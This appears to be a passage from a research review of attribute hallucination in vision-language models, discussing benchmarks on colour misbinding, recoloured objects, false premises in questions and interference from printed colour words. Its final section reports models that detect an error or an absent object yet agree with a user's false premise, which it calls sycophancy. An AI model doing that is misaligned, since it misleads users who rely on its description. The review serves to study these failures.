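Accuracy can vary with the form of the question, even within a single benchmark. *CDH-Bench* (2026) reports that, on pictures that agree with common sense, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 83% of the yes/no questions about attributes and 93% of the multiple-choice ones.

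A fairer comparison would use the same photographs, question format and checks for every attribute. Zhang and colleagues come closer by asking "Is the [object] [attribute]?" about colour, material and state in the VAW dataset. But their questions use 61 colour words, 45 material words and 11 state words, so the absent attributes may not be equally plausible across the three types.

### Attribute misbinding

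When a model gets an object's colour wrong, it may be giving the colour of another object in the picture. To trace such errors, Xu and colleagues built InstaBind-Lite from 524 images, most from the web or the COCO dataset. The images contain 529 groups of three to six objects of the same class, such as cars, cups or people in a row. The test covers only colour, which for people means the colour of their upper clothing. The researchers removed pictures with tiny or heavily hidden objects, strong reflections or uncertain colours.

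For each of the 1,773 objects, the annotations record its colour, its place in the row and its neighbours. The 9,580 questions take four forms:

- "What color is the leftmost car?"
- "Where is the red car?"
- "What color is the car to the right of the red car?"
- "Is the middle car red?"

A wrong answer counts as misbinding if it fits another object in the group, and as "out-of-set" if it fits none. For misbinding, the annotations list the matching object as the apparent source. An out-of-set colour may still appear elsewhere in the picture. For example, calling a white car green is out-of-set if no car in the row is green, even if there is a green bus behind them.

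The first three columns give percentages of all questions. The last gives the share of misbindings that involve a direct neighbour.

| Model | Correct | Misbinding | Out-of-set | From a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4 | 34.0 | 7.9 | 78.7 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2 | 19.0 | 7.1 | 80.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3 | 18.6 | 6.9 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9 | 13.7 | 7.1 | 82.7 |
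| InternVL3-8B | 76.7 | 14.0 | 7.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.1 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 84.6 |

Misbinding averaged 19.8% for the five open models and 7.6% for the two commercial ones. Out-of-set errors hardly differed between the two groups, so nearly all of the commercial models' advantage comes from fewer misbindings. Some out-of-set errors may be disagreements over borderline colours, which would affect weak and strong models alike.

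Xu and colleagues found that about 80% of errors come from neighbours, and they take this as evidence that similar objects next to each other compete inside the model. The evidence is weaker than it looks because most groups have only three objects, and in a row of three, both other objects are neighbours of the middle one. If each error came from a randomly chosen other object, roughly 60% to 66% would still come from a neighbour, depending on the question. The observed share is only about 10 to 25 points higher.

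The misbinding rate also includes guesses that happen to fit another object. When a model gives the wrong place for the red car, that place usually belongs to another car. With three cars of different colours, a model that picked a wrong colour at random from a list of 11 would name another car's colour 20% of the time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, misbindings make up 29% of all wrong answers, compared with 75% for LLaVA-1.5.

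To test whether other objects in the picture cause the errors, Xu and colleagues took the 4,261 questions that ask for the colour of one particular object, cropped each picture around that object, and asked again. LLaVA-1.5's misbinding rate fell from 34.3% to 15.2%, and its accuracy rose from 47.9% to 68.1%. MiniCPM-V-2.6 also improved clearly. For these models, the other objects seem to cause many of the errors.

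Cropping did not help the commercial models. Gemini's misbinding rate rose from 7.2% to 9.0%, and Qwen3-VL-Plus's rose from 8.9% to 10.0%. A model can't copy a colour from a car that is no longer in the picture, so some of the remaining errors must have another source, such as confusion between similar colours. However, the crops sometimes include part of a neighbouring car, and the researchers also had to reword the questions because terms like "leftmost" don't make sense when the picture shows one car.

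Xu and colleagues also asked the open models to list all the objects and their colours from left to right before answering. This reduced InternVL3's misbinding rate from 14.0% to 9.7% and slightly raised its accuracy. The longer instructions reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 54% to 32%.

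## What do models report when an object has an unusual colour, material or state?

If a model calls an ordinary strawberry red, the answer could come from the picture or from the model's language prior. A counterfactual image, such as one of a blue strawberry, helps to distinguish the two. If the model still answers "red", it is probably relying on the usual colour, since nothing in the picture is red. The answer "purple" is neither the pictured colour nor the usual one, so it more likely comes from poor perception or a disagreement about where blue ends and purple begins.

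If a model says a blue object is red, and such objects are usually red, that single answer is weak evidence that the model relied on its prior, because a model that picks colours at random will sometimes pick red. Showing that it relied on the prior requires many pictures, a count of how often the wrong answer is the usual property, and ideally the same questions about an ordinary version of each picture. Even then, the answer "red" doesn't show whether the prior outweighed a clear visual signal of blue or only filled in because that signal was missing.

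### Recoloured objects

Visual CounterFact, the dataset from *Pixels Versus Priors*, contains 575 pairs of pictures for testing colour. Many of the objects come from a survey in which people listed typical features of things. The researchers kept an object if at least 30% of people had named a particular colour for it, and used GPT-4o to help add more objects. Each object appears on a white background, and software shifts its hue while keeping the texture and shading. The new colour is unlikely for the object, and the researchers avoided pairing similar colours such as red and orange.

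Each picture comes with two questions, such as "What color is this strawberry?" (blue) and "What color are most strawberries?" (red). The researchers tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters each, all from early 2025 or before. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Question and picture | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This", usual colour | 82 | 85 | 87 |
| "This", unusual colour | 82 | 84 | 83 |
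| "Most", usual colour | 84 | 87 | 85 |
| "Most", unusual colour | 38 | 47 | 43 |

Recolouring the object lowered accuracy on the "this" question by at most about 4 points. When these models did make errors, they mostly confused neighbouring hues, such as gold and orange, so they rarely called a blue strawberry red.

The models did much worse on the "most" question, often giving the colour in the picture. The answer "blue" is wrong for strawberries in general, but it isn't an attribute hallucination, because the strawberry in the picture is blue. The result shows that a picture can override what a model has learned from text, even when the question asks for the learned fact.

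These are easy pictures, though, with one large object and no distracting background. The question also doesn't mention the usual colour.

### Unusual materials and states

Newer models make many more errors on *CDH-Bench*, which has 100 pairs of pictures that test attributes. In each pair, one picture shows an unusual colour (a blue banana), material (transparent wood), physical state or temperature, and the other shows an ordinary one. Image generators produced both pictures, with the scene as similar as possible. People then checked that the oddity was clear in the first picture and absent from the second.

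A model sees one picture at a time and answers a yes/no question and a multiple-choice question about it. The questions are worded the same way for both pictures in the pair. The four options are the visible property, the usual property and two others. The table gives percentage accuracy on the attribute questions. The last column, calculated from the published error rates, shows how often the model chose the usual property for an unusual picture.

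| Model | Yes/no: ordinary | Yes/no: unusual | Multiple choice: ordinary | Multiple choice: unusual | Chose the usual property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 | 85 | 93 | 84 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88 | 76 | 94 | 76 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86 | 78 | 93 | 69 | 24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89 | 71 | 94 | 69 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 62 | 92 | 58 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 68 | 97 | 58 | 37 |
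| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 86 | 70 | 94 | 54 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 90 | 65 | 94 | 53 | 43 |

On the multiple-choice questions, average accuracy fell from 94% for ordinary pictures to 65% for unusual ones. Depending on the model, 77% to 97% of wrong answers were the object's usual property, compared with the 33% expected from choosing randomly among the three wrong options. GPT-5.4, for example, chose the usual property for 37 unusual pictures and another wrong option for five.

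When models answer wrongly, they tend to give the object's usual property. But high accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't prove that a model can see the property in question. One of the researchers' pairs shows light foam and dense foam. A model that can't judge density from a photograph could answer "light and airy" both times, getting the ordinary picture right and the unusual one wrong. The researchers argue that a model with this pattern of answers has probably let its expectations override the visual evidence, but it may have been unable to see the property in either picture.

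The yes/no question about the foam is also flawed because it combines two claims, asking whether the foam is "light and airy and not dense and heavy", and because a photograph shows weight only indirectly. In the printed examples, the right answer is always yes for the ordinary picture and no for the unusual one, so a model that tends to answer yes would look the same as one that relies on the usual property. A tendency to answer yes can't explain the multiple-choice results, however, and on unusual pictures seven of the eight models did worse in that format than in the yes/no format.

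The attribute score also combines properties that differ widely in difficulty. Physical states were among the hardest subcategories in the benchmark, and Doubao was especially weak on temperature.

Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) edited real photographs for *ReactBench* instead of generating whole scenes. They looked for attributes that annotators had often recorded for an object, such as a squirrel's soft grey fur, and used an image-editing model to replace them, in this case with spiky quills. This part of the benchmark has 639 photographs with 12 questions each, in three formats and four wordings.

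Zhou and colleagues tested 13 open models. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy ranged from 35% for LLaVA-1.6-7B to 56% for Qwen3.5-27B. Reasoning improved accuracy for nine of the 11 models tested both ways, and the highest score with reasoning was 63%, for Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct.

Much of the difficulty comes from how the questions are worded. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 68% on direct questions but only 23% on questions that offer a choice between the usual property and an absurd one, such as whether the squirrel's fur is "soft and grey or liquid". The right answer is "neither", and a model that picks "soft and grey" may only be choosing the more plausible of two false options. Some other questions assume the false attribute, which can itself cause errors.

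Accuracy was highest (78%) when the question began with a reminder of what is typical, for example that squirrel fur is normally soft and grey. If the errors came simply from a strong association between squirrels and soft fur, the reminder should have increased them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the reminder makes models more vigilant. The word "normally" may also imply that the squirrel in the image is unusual.

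A language model then sorted the wrong answers by the reasoning that led to them. In 50% of cases, the tested model asserted the usual property without properly inspecting the picture. In 33%, it described the object but gave it the usual property, and in 13% it mentioned the odd property before returning to the usual one. The other 4% fell outside these groups. However, errors in all three groups were attributed to the language prior, and the classifier had no category for a property that the tested model failed to see, so the figures can't show how many errors the prior caused.

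The 13% figure is the most informative because the model's own text includes the correct property. But the wording of the question matters even in these cases. In the printed example, a model describes a sink as metallic and probably stainless steel, then answers "white ceramic" to a question that offered only "white ceramic" or "microscopic".

### Colouring an object step by step

Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, varied how much of an object is coloured. Their test, Graded Color Attribution, uses black-and-white line drawings of 220 objects and 25 abstract shapes. Software colours between 0% and 100% of the area of each object or shape in small square patches. Objects receive either their usual colour or an unusual one. The shapes have no usual colour, so they receive a random one.

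Every question has the form "What color is the apple in the image?" The researchers asked five models and, for a sample of the pictures, 173 people. The people chose between white, the colour under test and a third colour that was not in the picture.

The 0% condition is the clearest test of a language prior, because the drawing contains no colour. People never named a colour for these drawings, and neither did Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B named the object's usual colour in 15% to 25% of cases. None of the models named a colour for a blank shape, so when one of them calls a blank apple red, the colour must come from what the model has learned about apples.

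People and models also differed on objects with 20% of their area in the usual colour. All five models called most of these objects coloured, while about 70% of people's answers were still "white". When the usual colour covered more than 55% of an object, people and models nearly always named it. The models' answers about abstract shapes were close to people's, so the difference depends on recognising the object. People answered in much the same way for all three kinds of drawing.

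An apple that is 20% red has no single correct colour, so calling it red is not clearly a hallucination. Nemitz and colleagues therefore also asked models how much of an object must be red for it to count as red. For objects with a strong usual colour, GPT-5 mini's answers contradicted its own threshold in nearly 60% of cases. In one response, it gave a threshold of 50%, described the apple as mostly white, and answered "red". The researchers found that models can estimate the coloured share accurately, so poor perception is an unlikely cause of these errors.

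People didn't follow their rules exactly either. Those who stated a rule before seeing the pictures set the threshold at 60% on average but switched from "white" to the colour at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency to overestimate coloured areas. This is plausible because the gap did not depend on whether the object had a usual colour.

### Worked examples in the prompt

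If a model can see an unusual colour but answers from its prior, a few examples of correct answers might be enough to fix the error, whereas they shouldn't help much if it can't see the colour. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea without changing the model itself, by placing up to 32 pictures, each with a question and its correct answer, before the real question.

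One of their five tasks asks for the colour of an animal. For four sizes of Qwen3-VL, 16 examples changed accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

| Model size (parameters) | Unusual colour | Usual colour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | +0.3 | +6.2 |
| 8 billion | +6.7 | +3.3 |
| 32 billion | +15.3 | −3.8 |
| 235 billion | +18.9 | +2.3 |

Examples can help just by showing the form of the answer, but that should help about equally with usual and unusual colours. The smallest model may have learned only the form. The two largest models improved mainly on unusual colours, which suggests that they could already detect many of the colours they had been getting wrong.

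Wang and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations. They balanced the answers within each set of examples wherever possible, so copying the most frequent answer would not help. Both kinds of picture came from the same image generator, and two people labelled each picture without knowing the intended answer.

However, the examples mix usual and unusual pictures, so the model can infer that unusual colours are common in this test. Outside a test, nearly all animals have their usual colours. The model with 32 billion parameters would lose more on ordinary pictures than it gained on unusual ones unless more than about 20% of the pictures showed an unusual colour. The largest model gained on both kinds, but it had to process 16 extra pictures for every question.

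Wang and colleagues also found that examples are of limited use when the underlying visual ability is weak. Their other tasks cover counting, shape, direction and position, so we don't yet know whether examples would help with unusual materials or states.

### Odd edits, rare colours and unclear questions

A model can make an error on a counterfactual image for reasons other than the language prior. For example, the edit may make the object hard to recognise. *NEMO* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this, showed 26 models ordinary photographs of 45 kinds of fruit and generated pictures of the same fruits in colours they never have. The models had to name the fruit, so the benchmark doesn't measure attribute hallucination.

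Without a list of options to choose from, GPT-4o's accuracy at naming the fruit fell from 91% to 56%. People's accuracy also fell, from 97% to 87%, although Li and colleagues had manually checked that every fruit was still recognisable. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the pictures. Without a human score for comparison, readers of a benchmark can easily attribute all of it to the model.

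A rare combination of object and colour could also be hard to perceive. A vision encoder has probably processed very few blue strawberries in training, and it may represent them less accurately than red ones. Abstract shapes are only a partial control for this, because a model that recognises blue in a pentagon may still have trouble with blue on a strawberry. The kind of error is more informative. Poor perception should produce a variety of wrong answers, but in *CDH-Bench* most of them were the usual property. (A model that sees nothing clearly and guesses from its prior would still produce this pattern.)

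Unclear questions, like the one about the foam, are the third possibility. The studies guard against these problems in different ways:

| Study | Comparison with the unusual pictures | Check on the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| *Pixels Versus Priors* | The same object in its usual colour | GPT-4o rated the originals before recolouring |
| *CDH-Bench* | A matched ordinary picture and the same question | People checked both pictures |
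| Zhou and colleagues | None in the main results | People accepted only about 30% of the attribute edits |
| Nemitz and colleagues | Blank drawings, abstract shapes and human answers | GPT-4o mini checked the outlines |
| Wang and colleagues | Ordinary pictures from the same generator, and abstract stimuli | Two people labelled each picture blind |
| Li and colleagues | Ordinary photographs and human answers | Manual checks |

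The blank drawings avoid the first two problems because they contain no edit and no rare colour. They provide the best evidence that an object's usual colour alone can produce a false answer, but they test only colour in simple drawings. The evidence on materials and states comes from *CDH-Bench* and Zhou and colleagues, whose questions are more open to dispute.

Differences between the tests may also explain why three older models did so well with blue strawberries while GPT-5.4 failed on 42% of the unusual attributes in *CDH-Bench*. Hue is easier to see than density or temperature, and the multiple-choice questions include the usual property as an option.

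### Which parts of the model favour the picture?

Some researchers have looked for the conflict inside the language model. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, including those of the image vectors. Each layer also has a feed-forward block, which processes one position at a time.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma 3 on incomplete sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the". Without a picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. Across more than 430 such cases for each model, the usual word remained more probable than the word matching the picture in only 27% of cases for LLaVA-NeXT and 24% for Gemma 3.

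Ortu and colleagues then converted the output of each component into scores for the two words. In LLaVA-NeXT, attention tended to favour the word that matched the picture, while the feed-forward blocks tended to favour the usual one. The 20 heads that most favoured the picture's word directed about 60% of their attention to the picture, compared with just under 30% for the 20 heads that most favoured the usual word. Changing the attention weights of these heads could push the answer in either direction, so the heads help determine the answer.

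Most of these scenes show odd situations rather than objects with unusual attributes. The model also has to continue a sentence instead of describing the picture, so "moon" is a reasonable answer and not clearly a hallucination.

In its colour experiments, *Pixels Versus Priors* measured how a model's internal activity differs between questions about "this" object and questions about "most" objects of its kind, then added that difference to the model's activity while it was answering. This changed 90% to 94% of the targeted answers from the usual colour to the picture's colour. The reverse change worked in only 46% to 57% of cases.

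*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (June 2026) offers an explanation for this imbalance, using the same recoloured objects and five open models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. The researchers showed a model the blue strawberry twice, asking once for its colour and once for the colour that strawberries usually have. They copied the output of a single attention head from one run into the other and measured how much the answer changed. In each model, they found between 8 and 24 heads that strongly influenced which of the two colours it gave.

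Next, they switched off all of these heads. The answer to the "usually" question changed from the object's usual colour to its colour in the picture, such as from red to blue for the strawberry, in 68% to 96% of cases. Answers about the object in the picture changed in only 0.8% to 7.5%. The researchers conclude that the models give the picture's colour by default, and give the usual colour only when these heads override this default. The word "usually" in the question triggers this override. In Qwen and LLaVA, the heads then shift attention from the image to the text. In PaliGemma, they keep attending to the image but pass on different information.

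A second experiment suggests that the default is less absolute. The researchers searched for heads again, keeping the question fixed and changing the picture between the usual and unusual colours. In the smaller Qwen model, switching off the heads they found changed 41% of the answers about the picture and only 1% of the answers about the usual colour. Reporting the visible colour can therefore also depend on a small set of heads. The researchers emphasise that 41% is still well below the 68% to 96% in the main experiment, but the imbalance clearly depends on how they select the heads.

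A more serious limit for the study of hallucination is that the analysis includes a picture only if the model answers both questions correctly, giving blue for the pictured strawberry and red for strawberries in general. Between 73 and 212 of the 467 pictures passed this filter, depending on the model. Most of the others probably failed because the model answered both questions with the colour in the picture. But the filter also removes every case in which a model is shown a blue strawberry and answers "red" when asked for its colour.

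The same heads may cause these attribute hallucinations by intervening when the question doesn't call for it, or the blue signal may be too weak to produce the default answer. Switching off the heads in these cases would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the answer should change to blue only if the model had registered the colour.

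## Can the wording of a question produce a false attribute?

When a question contains a false attribute, a model can err just by accepting it. The attribute may be one wrong detail in a long, otherwise correct description, or it may be assumed in a question about something else. Text printed inside the picture can have a similar effect if it names a different colour from the one being asked about. These errors don't require an unusual object, such as a recoloured strawberry, so the language prior may even favour the right answer.

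### One wrong detail in a long description

Xiao and colleagues tested how the amount of detail in a question affects the open model InternVL3.5-14B. For each of about 2,000 examples, they wrote seven yes/no questions of increasing detail. The first question names a single object, and later questions add attributes and then relations to other objects. Every question contains exactly one error, so the right answer is always no.

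The examples come from two sets of pictures. On the simplest questions, the model wrongly answered yes about 20% of the time in one set and 42% in the other. On the most detailed questions, these false positive rates rose to about 80% and 85%.

The results fit better with a model that judges how well the whole description matches the picture, so that one error counts for less when everything else is right. A model that checked each detail separately, and answered no whenever one was wrong, would not show this pattern, because extra correct details would only give it more chances to say no by mistake.

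However, the kind of error also changes between levels, from an absent object to a wrong attribute or relation, which may be harder to spot even in a short question. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and their FINER benchmark (March 2026) separates the kinds of error into four settings. Three of them ask "Can you see ... in this image?" about several objects, several attributes of one object, or several relations. A question might describe a brown dog with floppy ears and a red collar when the collar is blue. Of the five answer options, one says yes and the other four say "No, but I can see" followed by different descriptions. The model has to reject the false description and choose the only one that is entirely right.

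The fourth setting uses "what" questions. Suppose a dog with brown fur is standing under a table. The positive question is "What is the dog with brown fur standing under?", and the right answer is the table. The negative question changes "brown" to "yellow". The options still include the table and three other objects, but the right answer is now a sentence saying that the dog's fur is brown, not yellow.

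Every negative question is paired with a positive one, and picking options at random would give a pair accuracy of 4%. It uses 560 photographs with human annotations (CompreCap) and 5,000 photographs whose details Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted from long human captions (DOCCI). The table shows pair accuracy, in percent, for the two settings that concern attributes:

| Model | Several attributes: CompreCap | Several attributes: DOCCI | "What": CompreCap | "What": DOCCI |
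|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 13.0 | 12.3 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.5 | 47.5 | 28.9 | 23.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.5 | 54.3 | 23.5 | 16.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 68.1 | 55.9 | 21.8 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 78.1 | 64.8 | 50.9 | 36.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.3 | 64.5 | 58.2 | 49.6 |
| People | 92.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |

Accuracy fell as questions listed more attributes, and it fell much less as they listed more objects. When a question named three objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about 15 points lower if the last one was wrong than if the first one was. The error position with the highest accuracy differed between models, so models do not consistently overlook the end of a question.

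Some of the false attributes may fit the picture. When Xiao and colleagues screened them with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the model picked the true attribute over four false ones in 91% of CompreCap cases and 88% of DOCCI cases. The human scores also come from only 20 questions per setting. Still, the gap between people and models on "what" questions is far too large for either problem to explain.

### A wrong attribute taken for granted

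InternVL3.5-14B got 68% of the pairs right when CompreCap questions asked about attributes directly, but only 22% when the questions presupposed an attribute. Both formats offer an answer that corrects the error, so the model could choose the correction without having to write it.

The two scores are not perfectly comparable. A "what" question includes all of the dog's recorded attributes and a relation, and the model also has to identify the table. The scoring is also harsh, because a model that always names the table gets every positive question right and every negative one wrong, for a pair accuracy of zero, even if it can see the dog's fur clearly.

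It is also debatable whether "the table" is a hallucination when the question wrongly calls the dog yellow. If the picture shows only one dog, the user obviously means that dog, and the answer is useful despite the error in the question. The answer doesn't repeat the false colour, but it leaves the error uncorrected, and a user checking a description of a lost dog could easily take it as confirmation. If there were two dogs, answering without a correction would be riskier, because the user might mean the other one.

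### What FINER-Tuning changes

FINER-Tuning trains a model on questions of these four kinds. A language model, Phi-4-14B, takes phrases from long captions and changes one detail in each, for example turning a chrome bumper into a yellow one. Each question has a preferred and a rejected answer for direct preference optimisation. The training also includes correct descriptions, so that the model doesn't learn to always answer no. It uses at most 160,000 examples and none of the pictures in the benchmark.

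Pair accuracy after this training was as follows, with the gain in points in brackets:

| Model | Several attributes: CompreCap | Several attributes: DOCCI | "What": CompreCap | "What": DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 38.4 (+25.4) | 29.4 (+17.1) | 22.1 (+6.8) | 18.5 (+5.2) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.0 (+4.5) | 52.2 (+4.7) | 34.8 (+5.9) | 28.0 (+4.6) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.9 (+6.4) | 60.1 (+5.8) | 34.2 (+10.7) | 23.7 (+6.9) |
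| InternVL3.5-14B | 78.9 (+10.8) | 65.0 (+9.1) | 30.1 (+8.3) | 23.0 (+7.4) |

InternVL3.5-14B improved most on questions about several relations, by 24.2 points. On AMBER's short attribute questions, the four models' scores changed by at most 1.6 points, and LLaVA-1.6's fell slightly. The training therefore helps mainly with detailed or misleading questions. It did little or no harm to general ability, since each model's average over six other benchmarks rose by between 0.3 and 1.9 points.

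Xiao and colleagues also trained InternVL3.5-8B on one kind of question at a time, using 160,000 examples each time. Training on attribute questions alone raised accuracy on those questions from 71.9% to 76.7%, but accuracy on "what" questions rose only from 25.5% to 26.5%. Training on "what" questions alone raised accuracy to 75.3% on attribute questions and 46.5% on "what" questions. Learning to reject a false attribute when asked about it directly therefore barely helped the model with questions that presuppose one. The model may already have been able to detect many of these attributes and needed to learn when to mention them.

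The training method matters as much as the questions. When the researchers trained the same model to imitate correct answers to negative questions, without preference pairs, its score on "what" questions rose to 38.7%. But its accuracy on RePOPE's simple questions about objects fell from 91.5% to 69.1%, probably because it had started to say that objects in the images were absent.

### Attention heads that copy the question

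*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the acceptance of false details to particular attention heads. It covers LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, three open models with about 7 billion parameters each.

The main experiment, published in January 2026, uses counting. The researchers asked a model how many objects a picture contained and kept the picture only if the answer was right. They then overstated the number by one to five, for example by asking the model to describe four waterlilies when there were three. With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number but repeated the false one in about 20% to 40% of cases. With more than four objects, they repeated the false number in up to 80% to 90% of cases, and a model described one picture of nine cats as showing fifty-nine.

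The researchers switched off heads one at a time to find the ones responsible. They replaced each head's output at every position with its average over all positions, which removes the head's information about particular words or parts of the image. They ranked the heads by how often this changed the false count to the true one, then switched off the highest-ranked heads together. Switching off three heads worked best for Qwen2-VL, and switching off ten worked best for each of the other models. Switching off ten in Qwen2-VL cut the success rate from 67% to 3%, apparently because it disrupted the model's ability to write an answer.

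The researchers then switched off the same heads in a test of colour, without searching again. The pictures came from Visual CounterFact, and the prompts named a colour one to three steps away from the true one on the colour wheel. For a red object, these were orange, yellow and green. The table gives the percentage of responses with the false and the true colour:

| Model | False colour: before | False colour: after | True colour: before | True colour: after |
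|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99 | 5 | 1 | 79 |
| Qwen2-VL | 80 | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| Janus-Pro | 85 | 45 | 15 | 45 |

The published reduction of "between 40% and 95%" is in percentage points (94, 59 and 41). Relative to the original number of errors, the reductions were 95%, 75% and 48%. Part of the improvement comes from the models leaving out the colour, which they did in 10% to 16% of responses after the change. But LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL gave the true colour in most cases, so it must have been available to the language model while it was repeating the false one.

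Five of the ten highest-ranked heads are the same in LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL. These models have different vision encoders but started from the same language model, which suggests that the copying began in that language model. Many of the heads are in the first layer, where the model has done little to combine the question with the picture.

Switching off the heads had small and mixed effects on other tasks:

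- **Counting without a false number:** accuracy rose by 4.4 points for LLaVA-OneVision and changed by about 1 point for the others.
- **Repeating a sentence on request:** Qwen2-VL fell from 100% to 96%, and the others did not change.
- **MM-Vet, a test of mixed skills:** Qwen2-VL lost 1.1 points and Janus-Pro lost 1.7, while LLaVA-OneVision gained 0.2.
- **POPE:** scores stayed the same or rose by 1 point.

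These tests would not detect one likely drawback, because heads that copy a user's mistakes may also carry a user's valid corrections, and none of the four tasks includes a correction.

### Colour words inside the picture

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What Color Is It?*, put the misleading word in the image itself. A picture might show the word "red" in blue letters below the printed question "What color is it?", and the right answer is blue. The Stroop test in psychology uses a similar conflict. People are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word names another colour.

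The researchers tested 12 models on 100 pictures of this kind and on 100 control pictures with neutral words such as "Saturday". The table shows percentages for eight of the models:

| Model | Neutral word: correct | Colour word: correct | Colour word: gave the colour it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75 | 31 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 64 | 55 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 42 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 54 | 5 | 93 |
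| Grok-4 | 52 | 43 | 25 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus-Thinking | 50 | 24 | 59 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 39 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31 | 0 | 100 |

The control pictures matter because the models often failed on them too. GPT-5 got only 58% right with neutral words and 42% with colour words, so the interference lowered its accuracy by about 16 points, compared with 49 points for Qwen3-VL-Plus.

Some of the wrong answers may come from an unclear task. The models had to answer the question in the picture, and a model could reasonably take "red" as a printed answer to "What color is it?" In one case, GLM4V-Thinking correctly identified the colour of the letters at the start of its reasoning but then chose the colour that the word named, so its error was in deciding which colour to report.

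Zhao and colleagues also replaced up to half the letters of each colour word with asterisks. InternVL3.5-14B then gave the named colour in 33% of cases, down from 100%. But the rate rose from 29% to 67% for GPT-5 and from 15% to 47% for GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that the GPT models may have treated the picture as a puzzle and filled in the missing letters.

When the question was also shown in colour, some models reported the colour of the question. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so for 74% of the pictures with neutral words. Those pictures had no colour word to mislead the model, so this looks more like attribute misbinding, or confusion about what "it" refers to.

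### Does a demanding tone make it worse?

*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) varies how forcefully a prompt demands an answer. Its 800 generated images show unreadable text, clocks without a readable time, and scenes that lack an expected object. It does not test colour, material or state, so its results are only indirect evidence about attributes.

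Each picture comes with five increasingly forceful prompts, from a mild question to an order to answer without refusing. The share of unsupported answers rose from 23% with the mildest prompt to 42% with the most forceful for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 39% to 64% for DeepSeek-VL-7B. For InternVL2.5-8B, it stayed between 14% and 15% across all five prompts. Gemma-4-E4B-IT's errors peaked with the middle prompt and almost disappeared with the most forceful one.

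The prompts used by Jiang and colleagues change the task as well as the tone, although they describe tone as the only change. For unreadable text, the mildest prompt asks whether a name is clearly visible, while the next asks the model to transcribe it. For absent objects, the two strongest prompts tell the model to choose "present" when in doubt. A model that follows this instruction needs less evidence to answer "present", whatever the tone. A cleaner test for attributes would keep the request the same ("What material is the jacket?") and vary only its politeness or urgency.

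### Failing to see or failing to object?

A model that agrees that a brown dog has yellow fur may have failed to detect the brown, or it may have detected it and agreed anyway. *PENDULUM* (2025) uses the term sycophancy for answers that contradict the visual evidence in order to agree with the user.

The closest existing comparison that helps to tell the two cases apart concerns objects. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, took 258 photographs and chose an absent object that looks like something in each picture, such as a magazine where there is really a newspaper. They then asked about the same absent object in two ways:

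- "Is the magazine in the image?" The models correctly said no in 77.8% of cases.
- "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" They rejected the premise in only 43.5% of cases.

These averages cover ten models, five of which were also tested in a reasoning mode. When the second type of question named an unrelated absent object, such as a television, the models rejected it in 72.8% of cases. A false premise is therefore most likely to mislead a model when something in the picture resembles what it describes. For attributes, this suggests that a model would accept "navy" more readily than "yellow" if the jacket is black.

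In reasoning mode, more than two thirds of the errors on the magazine type of question involved objects that the same model had correctly identified as absent when asked directly. Reasoning lowered the five models' average score from 61% to 40%. In one case that poor perception can't explain, Qwen3.5-Plus generated reasoning that a picture contained no licence plate and that it had to answer the question, then placed the plate to the right of a street sign.

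Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, found a similar split in a test without any pressure from a user. They replaced pictures with a black rectangle and asked nine open models the original questions. In 28% of cases, the change made statements such as "The image is completely black" much more probable and clearly affected the model's output, yet the model still gave an ordinary answer. Behaviour varied widely between models, with Pixtral-12B answering in 72% of cases and the Qwen3-VL models declining in 93% to 98%. A missing picture is much easier to detect than a wrong colour, but the result shows that a model can detect a problem without reporting it in its answer.

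An equivalent test for attributes would ask several questions about the same dog:

1. "What colour is the dog's fur?"
2. "Is the dog's fur yellow?"
3. "What is the dog with yellow fur standing under?"
4. The third question again, with the instruction "If the question contains a mistake, point it out."

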